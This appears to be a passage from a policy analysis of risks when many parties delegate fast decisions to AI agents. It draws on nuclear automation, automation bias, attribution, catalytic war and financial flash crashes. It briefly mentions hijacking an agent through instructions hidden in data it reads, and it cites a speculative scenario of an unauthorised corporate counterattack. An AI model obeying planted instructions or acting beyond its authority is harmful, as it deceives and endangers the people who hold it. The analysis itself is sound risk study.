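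Doubts about machines can also discourage an attack. *Article Review 137* (Grauer, 2020) summarises Horowitz's argument in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that fast autonomous weapons could give an advantage to whoever strikes first. But leaders might hesitate because they would not know how reliable their own weapons were or how their opponent's were programmed to respond. The same uncertainty could feed an arms race if fear of a rival's progress outweighed officers' unease about unproven systems. Horowitz thought this unlikely in the short term and was less sure about the long term.

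### Perimeter

The best-known case of nuclear automation is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union worked on during the Cold War. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack had killed the country's leaders, and had little to do with acting faster than an opponent.

According to accounts collected by Horowitz and colleagues, officers would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, it would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missile silos.

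Former Soviet officials disagree about how much of this existed. Some said the Soviet Union investigated the system, and possibly developed it, but never put it into service. They may have meant only a fully automatic version. Others said it was active but didn't make clear how much of it was automatic. In the version above, a person still makes the final decision to launch, but the machine decides when that authority passes from the country's leaders to a few officers in a bunker.

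According to former officers, Perimeter was meant to influence Soviet leaders. This would explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, even though secrecy seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. A leader who believed that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait when a warning was ambiguous. Perimeter affected the strike threshold by reducing what the leadership would lose by waiting. But a false detection during a communications failure could give control of nuclear weapons to officers who had no way to ask what had happened.

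Delegation can ease the pressure to use weapons before an enemy destroys them, but it also creates a new way for an accident to escalate. Some American strategists have found this trade-off attractive. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack.

### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader who made it can still back down. A machine that launches automatically removes that choice. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other has to swerve.

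Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether a nuclear threat is more convincing when an AI system, rather than a leader, controls the launch. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants read that Putin himself would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

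Participants who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin kept control. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% versus 10.9%), but between 42% and 47% of each group supported defying it. Automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points.

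A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the statements about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz tested both versions of the threat on 117 members of the British Parliament. The politicians were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Yet they estimated the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, and they did not think automation made an accident more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Together,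 the three studies provide reasonable evidence that automated threats can have an advantage, but not that the advantage comes from making politicians think nuclear use is more likely.

The scenario also had intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on. This removed a major practical difficulty, because software is hard to show to an opponent. Horowitz and colleagues liken a state that automates its weapons but cannot prove it has done so to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know he has lost control of the car.

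If the threat works, g should be larger in the delegation game, because the holder gains something besides speed. The risk of accidents may add to that gain, since an opponent that fears an accidental launch has more reason to give way.

### Trusting machines too much or too little

The game so far assumes that holders know the accident cost. In practice they have to guess it, and they can be badly wrong. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can lead people to follow its bad advice or to miss a problem because no alarm has sounded.

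During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. People had the final decision in both cases, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems instead of using their own judgement. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

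Kahn and colleagues measured both errors in their own experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then usually received advice, which might be wrong, from what the instructions called an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. They compared the results with those of 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

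In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed that advice to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated from a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials.

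The cadets were also more likely to change their answers when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the difference, but their design could not establish this, and the public survey took place three years earlier. Students identifying pictures for a little course credit were also in a very different position from a crew that believed an aircraft was about to attack. The experiment is better evidence that automation bias varies between groups than that officers will resist it in war.

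Horowitz and colleagues warn that users may also come to trust a warning system because it works well throughout peacetime, even though it has not been tested in a crisis. Users can also give a system information that reflects their own fears. During the Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer program called VRYAN to alert leaders when a pre-emptive nuclear strike had become necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched the leadership's belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win by striking first, and the program's assessments then reinforced that belief.

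Horowitz describes how trust may change over a technology's life. Early enthusiasm leads people to expect more than the technology can deliver, and automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. After accidents and disappointments, they trust it too little even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. He warns that this model is only notional, since accidents can turn an organisation against a technology altogether and different users may be at different stages. In earlier research with Kahn, he found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence.

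In the delegation game, if the true accident cost is 6 but both holders believe it is 2, both delegate and each loses 12. If engineers later reduce the true cost to 2 but the holders believe it is still 6, neither delegates and neither loses anything. Too little trust protects them here, but it would be harmful if it also led them to ignore a good detector that could expose a false alarm, the danger Horowitz emphasises. Accurate beliefs do not remove the dilemma, because two holders that correctly put the cost at 2 will still both delegate and each lose 4.

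### Restraints inside and outside the military

The main objection to the race argument is that armed forces do not want to lose control of their weapons. Horowitz argues that leaders want to decide for themselves when a conflict escalates, and that militaries want their systems to work. A system with serious safety flaws does not work well, however fast it is. AI is difficult to test, which has been a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. The problem is worse for nuclear warning, because software has no large sets of real attacks to learn from.

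The US Air Force's decision to put a crew on its new B-21 bomber fits this view, and one of its generals said he particularly wanted a person on board for nuclear missions. Russia's plan for Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, fits it less well. Grauer also cites Caitlin Talmadge's study of the Cold War, which found that new technologies rarely created incentives to escalate by themselves and more often accelerated pressures that had political and military causes.

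Leaders may also delegate decisions to machines because they want more control. An autocrat who fears that his soldiers would disobey an order or turn against him may prefer machines that a few loyal people can operate from a central post. Horowitz thinks this fear might also lead such a ruler to accept more risk in automating nuclear forces.

These restraints apply unevenly to other holders. A company has customers, insurers and courts to worry about, and it wants its software to work. But it can repair the damage from most of its accidents, so its e may be low. Delegation also saves it money whatever its rivals do. If replacing the night shift with an agent is worth 2 in the game, an accident cost of 4 no longer deters either side. Both delegate, and each loses 6 after counting the savings.

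Armed groups' incentives to hand decisions to machines are less clear. *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk summary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, includes non-state actors among those developing autonomous weapons. Their commanders may want to control when fighting starts as much as generals do, and a group scattered among civilians may be difficult to destroy in a quick attack, so it has less need to act fast. But it may have too few trained fighters to supervise the weapons it deploys, and it has fewer engineers to test them.

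Criminals have the least reason to hold back from delegating decisions to agents, because most of the damage from their mistakes falls on other people. They still want tools that work, since a gang whose agent destroys the files it meant to hold for ransom has nothing to sell back. Suppose a gang loses 1 from its own accidents and a port loses 4 from them, and the port would lose another 4 from accidents of its own. The gang delegates whatever the port does. The port then loses 9 if it keeps people in charge and 8 if it delegates, so it delegates too, and it cannot change this by reassuring the gang. A shipping company that trades with the port now has to deal with the port's agent as well, and it cannot tell whether the agent is there to stop criminals or to get ahead of the company.

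## How the number of holders changes the danger

The port now has to worry about a gang, a shipping company and perhaps a dozen other parties. The simplest argument that this is dangerous rests on counting pairs. Two holders form a single pair, ten form 45 and fifty form 1,225, because n holders form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair has a 0.1% chance per year of an incident that escalates, and that incidents in different pairs are independent. With m pairs, the chance of at least one escalating incident in a year is

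1 − 0.999^m,

which comes to 0.1% for two holders, 4.4% for ten and 71% for fifty.

### Which pairs count

Most pairs of holders have no serious dispute. If each of the fifty holders has one with only two others, there are 50 hostile pairs instead of 1,225, and the yearly chance falls to 4.9%. The danger then grows roughly in proportion to the number of holders instead of its square. But agents can clash even when their holders have no dispute, as the port's and the shipping company's did. Such accidents can happen between any two holders whose agents can reach each other's systems, and an open network may have many more of these pairs than hostile ones.

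Incidents also tend to come in clusters. Suppose that one year in ten brings a serious flaw in widely used software, which raises the risk to 1% per pair, and that the other nine years carry no risk. The average risk per pair is still 0.1%. With fifty holders, the chance of at least one escalating incident in any year drops from 71% to 10%, but a bad year brings about twelve of them. Diplomats and engineers who could handle one such incident a year might be unable to handle twelve.

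The risk per pair may change as holders multiply. Going from ten holders to fifty leaves the total danger about the same only if the risk in each pair falls to one twenty-seventh of its earlier level. Brito and Intriligator (1996) made this point about nuclear weapons in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*. To predict whether another nuclear power makes a deliberate nuclear war more or less likely, a model has to estimate how much each country's chance of starting one changes, which most models in economics and political science cannot do. They advised caution about the whole formal debate and thought that accidents and other inadvertent behaviour probably mattered more.

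### Ten rivals and no obvious target

In the simple first-strike game, a holder with a threshold of one third attacks when it thinks the chance of its rival attacking is greater than one third. Suppose this holder has ten rivals, each with a 4% chance of attacking during a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 33.5%, which is just above the threshold.

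The holder still has no reason to strike any one of them. With the original losses of 20, 60 and 100, it expects to lose 4 by waiting for a particular rival and 21.6 by attacking that rival first, and attacking one leaves the other nine as dangerous as before. Attacking makes sense only if the holder can disarm all ten at once with no greater losses than in a single attack. In that case, it expects to lose 33.4 by striking and 33.5 by waiting. These figures are only illustrative, because the 4% is invented and ten rivals in the same crisis would hardly decide independently.

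A frightened holder with no target may instead let its agents act on weaker evidence, which makes mistaken attacks more likely, or it may protect itself, for example with backups. If backups reduce the loss per attack from 100 to 65, they cut the holder's expected loss from about 33.5 to 21.8, because they work whichever rival attacks.

Something similar appears in nuclear strategy. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, calculated the major nuclear powers' incentives to attack first in every possible coalition. They found that small or medium-sized missile defences in the United States and Russia usually reduce stability when they are the only two powers, but increase it when there are several. The defences make the two defended countries more tempted to strike and the others less tempted, and the second effect is larger. This result depends on particular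 arsenals and may not carry over to software. *Multipolar nuclear stability* (1998) still described the effect of additional armed sides as "not well understood".

### When the victim does not know who attacked

The victim of an attack can usually guess who did it when there are only two holders, but with ten holders it has nine suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several possible attackers and has only imperfect evidence, so it can miss an attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one.

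If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the defender's suspicion of attacker i after seeing a piece of evidence is

p_i π_i / (p_1 π_1 + p_2 π_2 + … + p_n π_n),

where p is how readily each party attacks when it has the chance, and π is the chance that its attack would leave that evidence. The defender retaliates when its suspicion is high enough to justify the risk of a mistake.

Suppose the port suspects only a rival port and a gang, and retaliates when it is at least 60% sure who attacked. It finds evidence that is three times as likely to follow an attack by the rival port as an attack by the gang. If both were equally likely to attack, the port is 75% sure that the rival did it, and retaliates. If the gang becomes three times as likely to attack, the same evidence makes the port only 50% sure, so it holds back. The rival port can now attack with less risk of retaliation, although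 nothing about it or the evidence has changed.

Baliga and colleagues write that the other attackers can "hide behind" the most aggressive one. A new aggressive holder can therefore weaken deterrence between parties that have no dealings with it. The effect is limited because suspicion depends on how aggressive each party is compared with the others. If every attacker became twice as active, each would be at least as suspect as before.

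Russian military intelligence apparently used this kind of cover when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a natural suspect because of earlier attacks, including one on Sony Pictures. A mistake in 1998 came closer to causing military action. While preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, the United States discovered intruders in its military networks who seemed to be operating from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

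Better investigation can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender retaliates only when it is more than half sure who attacked, and a certain kind of evidence makes it 70% sure. It retaliates every time it sees that evidence. It then adopts a more precise test, which makes it 95% sure in half of these cases and 45% sure in the other half. It now retaliates only in the first half, so about a third of the guilty attackers who used to face retaliation escape it. Baliga and colleagues show that pursuing certainty too far can weaken deterrence in this way, and that detecting more attacks can also weaken it if the attackers are hard to identify. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, as does detecting attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed, provided this doesn't make the attacker any harder to identify.

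Agents may make evidence about who launched an attack less informative. States already route attacks through criminals and other countries. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that states could place autonomous agents around the world that have few features linking them to their owners. An attacker could also take over someone else's agent, for example by hiding instructions in data that many programming agents read. The evidence would then correctly identify the machine that did the damage but point to an innocent holder.

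*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further and warns that confident attribution will become impossible. That seems too strong, since American investigators saw through the false trail at the Olympics. But they had far longer than the nine seconds it took the port and the shipping company to disable each other's systems.

### Provoking a war between others

In a *catalytic war*, a third party sets two others against each other. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately trigger a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The idea already had its own academic literature by the time *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) appeared, but no such nuclear war happened, and many came to regard the scenario as unworkable.

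Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that catalytic nuclear war has become more plausible because deceiving a nuclear power is easier than building a bomb. His shorter account for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes a "double-sided" attack, in which someone secretly attacks two states and leads each to blame the other. In another scenario, hackers plant a faked video in one state's intelligence systems that shows its rival's commanders planning a surprise attack.

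The closest real example in that account is a false news report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. It is worrying that a minister believed the report, but he only tweeted, and a denial from Israel's defence ministry was enough to settle the matter. The scenarios that end in war are invented, and they depend on leaders acting before anyone checks the facts.

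Software agents make the check easier to skip. A gang that wanted to harm both the port and the shipping company could send one suspicious scan through the company's machines and let the two agents attack each other. It would need no weapon of its own and might never have to enter the port's network.

As the number of holders rises, opportunities for a third party to provoke a pair of them grow faster than the number of pairs. Two holders have no third party. With ten, each of the 45 pairs has eight possible provokers, which makes 360 combinations, and with fifty there are 58,800. Very few third parties would have a motive, so these counts are a poor guide to how often provocation would happen.

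A provoker may also have a stake in the original dispute. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a robotics company destroys foreign spy drones over its facilities and launches an unauthorised counterattack abroad. When its own government tries to restrain it, the company secretly attacks that government to distract it and make it readier to fight the foreign state. The government discovers the source and responds with military force, and robotics companies elsewhere take up arms against their own governments. The scenario is speculative and its later steps are hard to believe, but the early ones are easier to believe because a company that has already acted without permission has a reason to want its government to see the foreign state as the real enemy.

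### Allies and bystanders

Attacking one holder can leave the attacker exposed to the others, because it may use up its best exploits, reveal how its agents work and leave its own network poorly watched. If this exposure lowers a holder's payoff by 20 whenever it strikes, its threshold for striking in the simple game rises from one third to two thirds.

But a third party can make a quick attack more attractive. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, recalls that Germany's plan going into the First World War was to defeat France before Russia could mobilise, because this seemed the only way to avoid fighting on two fronts. A holder that expects two rivals to combine against it has a similar reason to disable one before the other is ready.

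Alliances add uncertainty about who will join a fight. Waltz thought that states misjudge their own strength less often than the strength and reliability of a coalition against them, and he preferred a world with two great powers for this reason. With several powers, he wrote, there are too many for anyone to see clearly what is happening and too few for anyone to ignore it. Taken literally, this suggests that danger need not rise steadily with the number of holders. Five powerful holders could be harder to manage than two, while among five thousand small holders, a quarrel between two may not matter to the rest.

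Deterrence theory has mostly studied pairs of actors. Zagare (2025), in *Tri-polar Deterrence*, asks when deterring two challengers requires a new theory. If the challengers have separate disputes with the defender, it can prepare for the harder one and will usually be ready for the easier one too. If they act together, it can treat them as one opponent. The difficult case, which he calls the "three-body problem", arises when one challenger moves only after the other has upset the status quo. A gang that waits until the port's staff are busy with the shipping company would be an example. At machine speed, the gang might have only seconds to take advantage, so it would need an agent with standing permission to attack.

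The Wilson Center (2023) argues that the emergence of three major nuclear powers and the dangers over Ukraine and Taiwan threaten crisis stability and arms-race stability. Holders of software agents may be even harder to separate in a conflict, because many of them rent computers in the same data centres. An attack on one customer's agents could also shut down a hospital's agents. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* raises the questions of how much an attack on an adversary's AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, and whether AI companies and scientists become lawful targets if a military relies on their systems. It calls for international norms on these questions. Until holders agree on such norms, neither an attacker nor its victim can be sure how bystanders will react.

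### The case that wide holding is safer

If fifty holders have similar abilities, disabling one gains the attacker very little. The attacker still faces 48 others, any of which may take what the victim lost or decide that the attacker is too dangerous to leave alone. A first strike against one rival would not let the attacker dominate the rest, so the most frightening reason to attack largely disappears. This would be an improvement over a contest between two holders, in which one successful attack could decide the outcome.

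Holders can also defend one another. If the port reports how an intruder got in, every other port can close the same hole within a day. The exploit is then less likely to work again, so the intruder has reason to save it for a more important occasion. If there were only two holders, the victim would have nobody to warn. Hammond and colleagues concede that their account of the risks almost entirely neglects such benefits, which include greater robustness, help with cooperation, and wider access to the technology.

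In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Deutsch and Singer argued that a country must devote some minimum share of its attention to another before it moves towards war with it. As the number of countries grows, each gets a smaller share. A state that divides its attention equally gives all of it to a single rival, 11% to each of nine rivals and 2% to each of 49. If a serious quarrel needs 10%, the state with nine rivals already gives each of them enough, but the state with 49 would have to take all its attention away from about four others to start one. In their model, a system of many powers still destroys itself eventually, but it is much more stable than a system of two tight blocs.

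The boldest argument that more holders can mean less danger concerns nuclear weapons. Knopf's *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* describes scholars who see virtually no risk that further spread would lead to a nuclear detonation, and who think it would make major conventional wars much less likely. In the classic statement of this view, Waltz argued that nuclear weapons could make war so destructive that even ambitious leaders become careful. By 1981 seven countries had them, counting India and Israel, and none had gone on military adventures because of them. Waltz found it odd to expect new nuclear states to do to one another what the existing ones had never done.

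### The case that it is not

Waltz's argument depends on fear of ruin, but most attacks by software agents don't threaten ruin. He gives an example of how states act without that fear. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia, so they acted hastily and on little information, and blundered into the Crimean War. By the same reasoning, cheap agents that do limited damage could make their holders careless.

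He also thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons spread slowly, since rapid change can be unsettling. Open-weight models can spread much faster, because a company can download one in an afternoon. He did not think that more nuclear states would produce more great powers, since a great power also needs a strong economy and military, and he expected two powers to remain dominant. His case for wider spread is therefore compatible with his view that many great powers are more dangerous than two, but it offers little reassurance if agents narrow the gap between large and small holders.

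The attention argument also weakens when software monitors the rivals. A holder can run a separate copy of its agent for each of 49 rivals, and all the copies can act on the same night.

Having many holders reduces the reasons for deliberate attack much more than it reduces mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent in this debate, doubted that organisations behave as carefully as Waltz assumed. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes him describing nuclear weapons in the hands of "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations". Hudson Institute's *Some Problems in the Near Future* argues that more organisations with different standards of training and discipline mean more chances for someone to misunderstand an order or act without authority. It adds that such a mistake need not start a chain reaction, and that small accidents may create pressure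 for reform.

In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan supports sharing some safety technology with new nuclear states but warns that this would backfire if it persuaded them that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. This resembles the delegation game, in which safer agents lead more holders to remove people from the decision.

Mutual checks also need someone who can enforce them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three settings for AI agents. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In the third setting, failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover. The port can correct its own agent and complain to the shipping company about theirs, but it can't correct a stranger's agent and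 has no one to complain to. Other holders can't punish an attacker they haven't identified, and they may punish the wrong holder.

The optimists have the stronger case on deliberate attacks, at least while no holder can disable many others at once, but the pessimists have the stronger case on accidents and mistaken identity. The nuclear record cannot show which of these matters more, because it covers only a few states, each with strong reasons to guard its weapons closely.

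### Holders that share a model

Both cases treat the holders as separate decision-makers, but many will run the same few models, since a small business has every reason to choose the cheapest one that works. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study of AI forecasters in a prediction market, where people or programs bet on future events. It found that ten forecasters were worth about as much as 1.4 independent ones.

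The usual formula for this kind of overlap shows how much agreement that implies. If every pair among n forecasters has the same correlation ρ, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ten forecasters, an effective number of 1.4 requires a correlation of about 0.68. At that correlation, even a million forecasters would count as fewer than 1.5 independent ones. The forecasters in the study had all been trained on human preferences, which may have made them more alike, and predicting events is a different task from judging whether a scan is hostile. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a port's agent and a neighbour's will make the same mistake, but it suggests that ten agents with similar training may provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

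This changes the earlier calculations. If every copy of a model mistakes the same pattern of traffic for an attack, the errors happen together, as in the year with twelve incidents. A second opinion from another holder's agent adds little if that agent runs the same model. In the strike example, a 4% chance of attack from each of ten rivals could mean that all ten attack on the same occasion. The chance of any attack would then be only 4%, but the holder would face ten attackers at once.

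Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of many agents that share one underlying AI model. Ordinary errors average out as the number of agents grows, but the risk from a fault in the shared model remains. They use illustrative figures and leave fitting them to real data for later work. The basic result does not depend on the exact figures, because every added agent has the same fault.

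A shared model also attracts attackers. Finding a way to disable it may take about the same effort whether five holders use it or five thousand, but the attacker gains more with each additional holder. An attacker could then disarm many rivals with the effort needed to disarm one, which the strike example treated as an exception. Much of the case for wide holding assumes that this is impossible.

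A holder can protect itself by running a different model from its rivals, or by keeping a second one in reserve. Either step costs money, and others share the benefit because fewer systems then fail at once. Nagaraj and Lee find that organisations connected in this way spend too little on prevention when each decides alone, and that the shortfall grows with the harm one organisation's failure can do to the others.

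## Cascades: what trading algorithms show

Many actors have run fast automated agents against one another in financial markets for decades, and exchanges record every trade. Researchers can use these records to follow a cascade second by second and to distinguish it from one firm's software repeating an error.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4%. They lost another 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of a joint report on the crash by two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The rapid fall started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

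Investors were nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Traders call these offers the market's depth. When depth is low, a large sale pushes the price down further.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

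Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and seldom hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. In those minutes they also traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. The mutual fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although long-term buyers had probably not absorbed what it had already sold. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

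Then the fast traders ran short of outside buyers and began passing contracts to one another. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) confirms these figures from the exchange's records. The regulators called the pattern a "hot-potato" effect. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

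At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain in the 2017 version of their study that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through until an auction had set a new price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery depended on buyers coming back, not on stopping the original seller.

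FIA, a futures industry body, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal after the five-second pause, but that market depth stayed much lower than before. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports the committee's warning that five seconds might be too short after major news.

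### Separate pauses and vanishing buyers

A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their software to pause after a sharp price move so that staff had time to think. The fall in the E-mini triggered many of these pauses at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

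Some firms returned with less favourable prices, and many withdrew altogether. Orders to sell at any price then reached *stub quotes*, placeholder offers that firms post far from the market price only because the rules require them to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

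The pause in E-mini trading applied to everyone and gave buyers time to return, whereas firms that paused on their own removed buyers from the market. Each firm had a good reason to stop and check, but when all of a share's usual buyers do so at once, no one is left to buy it. The regulators also concluded that one firm's withdrawal may matter little, while many simultaneous withdrawals can cause a crisis. The existing market-wide halts did not help because the fall was never large enough to trigger them.

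### Whether the fast traders caused it

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every regular E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including which account made it. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded on the day of the crash, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders. They compared second-by-second changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in the price. While prices were falling, the relationship was almost the same as on the three earlier days, but it changed for 179 slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day without building up large holdings.

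The fast traders were also too small to have absorbed the sale. Together, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. During the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold a net total of about 83,600 contracts, while investors building up holdings bought a net total of about 49,700. The gap of nearly 34,000 contracts was more than eight times the fast traders' largest combined holding. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

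Fast traders made the fall worse by trading as they did every day. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of the purchases that accepted a standing offer, but nearly 58% of those that took the last 100 contracts before the price rose. Buying those last contracts made the price move a few milliseconds sooner. This costs slower traders little in a calm market, but when prices are already falling fast, it makes standing ready to buy riskier. Slower market makers then hold less or leave, so the next sale moves the price further.

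This part of the explanation is less certain than the trading figures. The CFTC shut off academic access to the data after the first results appeared, and Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure the cost that fast traders impose on market makers. The 2017 version draws no causal conclusions from the comparison of holdings and prices. It also notes a dispute over the mutual fund's role. The data firm Nanex argued that none of the fund's orders would execute immediately, while the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of them would.

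Even so, no one has identified a malfunction in the crash. The mutual fund's program followed its 9% rule, and the fast traders' programs kept to their usual pattern. Testing any of them alone on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing wrong.

### Knight Capital

Two years later, a single firm's software did go wrong. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital was handling 212 small customer orders. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, its system sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes and completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted the firm.

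The cause was a known coding defect that left Knight's system unable to recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more (UNSW, *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*). Advisor.ca, a Canadian financial news site, reports that Knight also lacked a control to compare the orders leaving this system with those that had entered it. Internal emails had mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

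Knight's software would have kept sending orders even if every other trader had behaved as usual. The damage grew at a high but fairly steady rate, and Knight could have stopped it by switching off one system. Its staff had a warning beforehand and 45 minutes to intervene, though the software's speed made their delay expensive.

During the Flash Crash, by contrast, no firm could have ended the fall by fixing its own software, and a fast trader that stopped trading would have left the market with one fewer buyer.

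### The arithmetic of a cascade

The *branching ratio*, R, is the average number of further actions that one action sets off. One initial action leads on average to R actions in the first round, R² in the second and so on. When R is below one, the average total, including the first action, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

This comes to 2 actions when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small increase in R therefore adds far more actions when R is already close to one. The total is the same whether the rounds last a second or a day, but a fast cascade may be over before anyone notices it.

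Above one, the average number of actions grows every round, and speed determines how much damage occurs before anyone can intervene. If people need a time T to notice a cascade and halt it, and each round takes a time t, activity has by then multiplied by

R^(T/t).

Suppose R is 1.1, meaning each action triggers 1.1 more on average, and people need a minute to respond. If each round of reactions takes one second, activity grows about 300-fold in that minute, and a single trigger leads to more than 3,300 actions. If each round takes a minute, equally reactive agents increase activity only 1.1-fold, and the trigger leads to about two actions.

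These are averages, and many chains die out early even when R is above one. If each action sets off others independently and at random, about 82% of chains that start from one trigger at R = 1.1 die out before growing large. The port and the shipping company could therefore see several small incidents end this way and wrongly conclude that their agents were safe together.

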